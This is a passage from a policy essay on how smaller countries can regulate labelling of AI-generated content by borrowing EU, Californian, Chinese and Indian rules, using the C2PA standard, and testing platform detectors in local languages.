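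Regulators can already coordinate through the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which Australia, Britain, Fiji and Ireland started in 2022 and South Korea, South Africa and others later joined. The network cannot fine anyone or issue orders, but its members can run upload tests together. This would be particularly useful to Fiji, whose market is far too small to put pressure on a platform by itself. If a platform labelled a clip in London but not in Suva, it would then have to explain the difference.

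The Grok blocks suggest that states can act at the same time without a treaty, although missing labels would rarely seem as urgent.

### Copying a standard word for word

A smaller state can also adopt a larger market's rule, which companies have already paid to comply with. If Vietnam accepts the signed metadata and watermark that the EU's code calls for, a provider that has signed the code has nothing more to build. But if Vietnam requires an extra field or a different watermark, the provider must redesign its system for a market that brings in a fraction of a percent of its revenue, and may switch the tool off there.

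Copying also has a diplomatic advantage. The US government could hardly accuse a small country of discrimination for applying California's rules to the same companies. Copying EU rules would probably give less protection against that accusation, since American officials have fought hard against European digital rules.

"Word for word" should apply to the technical format more than to the whole law. A state that copied Article 50 in full would also copy its exemption for private individuals and its lack of a direct duty on platforms. A more useful law could combine several sources:

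- the EU's duty on providers to mark their output;
- California's duties on platforms to look for the marking, show what it says and leave it in place;
- China's distinction between confirmed, possible and suspected AI content;
- India's duty on large platforms to check what uploaders declare.

Each part already applies to companies somewhere, but not always to the same ones. Meta has never had to grade its labels as Chinese platforms do, so that part would be new work for it. The first two parts are the safest to copy because the big American companies already face both under US or EU law.

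A state that borrows a rule or standard also has to decide whether its law will follow later changes. If the law refers to the C2PA standard "as amended", an industry group can change what the law requires without a vote in parliament, but a law that names one version may be out of date within a couple of years. A sensible compromise is to put the labelling duty in the statute and let a ministry approve new versions of the standard after a short consultation.

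Critics object that borrowed rules ignore local languages and harms. A platform's classifier may work worse on speech or text that was rare in its training data. Sekwenz warns that labelling errors may fall unevenly across languages, cultures and forms of expression, and cites research that found inconsistencies between languages in Twitter's warning labels. Viewers may also be unable to read a label, or may not understand a small "AI" icon that they have never seen explained.

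Harms also differ between countries. The EU's definition covers content realistic enough to pass as authentic. Rijsbosch and colleagues noted that some content outside it, such as clearly stylised pictures of politicians, could still do harm. In a country with ethnic violence, an obviously artificial cartoon of one group attacking another might be more dangerous than a realistic clip of a minister. Cloned voices in private chats could also matter more than videos in a public feed, and borrowed platform rules often do not cover private messages.

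Supporters of copying can answer most of the language objection by separating the machine-readable marking from the label viewers see. Software can read metadata or a watermark whatever language the clip is in. The state can set its own rules for the label, including the national language, the wording, and a spoken notice for people who cannot read. Translating a label costs little. Singapore already gets Facebook to show notices that only people in Singapore see, so it is realistic to demand that platforms add a local label to content with a foreign marking.

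The case for relying on larger markets' rules is weaker for AI-content detectors. If a detector performs badly on Khmer speech, a state cannot fix it by translation, and copying the law of a country where the detector works well would not reveal the problem. The state would need to test the platform by uploading clips in its own languages.

A state that copies a labelling rule can still use other laws against local harms. An AI label would do little about the cartoon because viewers already know that it is not real. Laws on incitement or fraud are better suited to such cases, though governments can abuse those too. It is harder to settle who decides what the shared standard covers. The European Commission's AI Office invited international observers to join the drafting of its code, so a smaller state can at least raise problems with its languages before companies build the system. Companies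 can much more easily refuse a request from a market with 0.4% of the revenue once they have built it.
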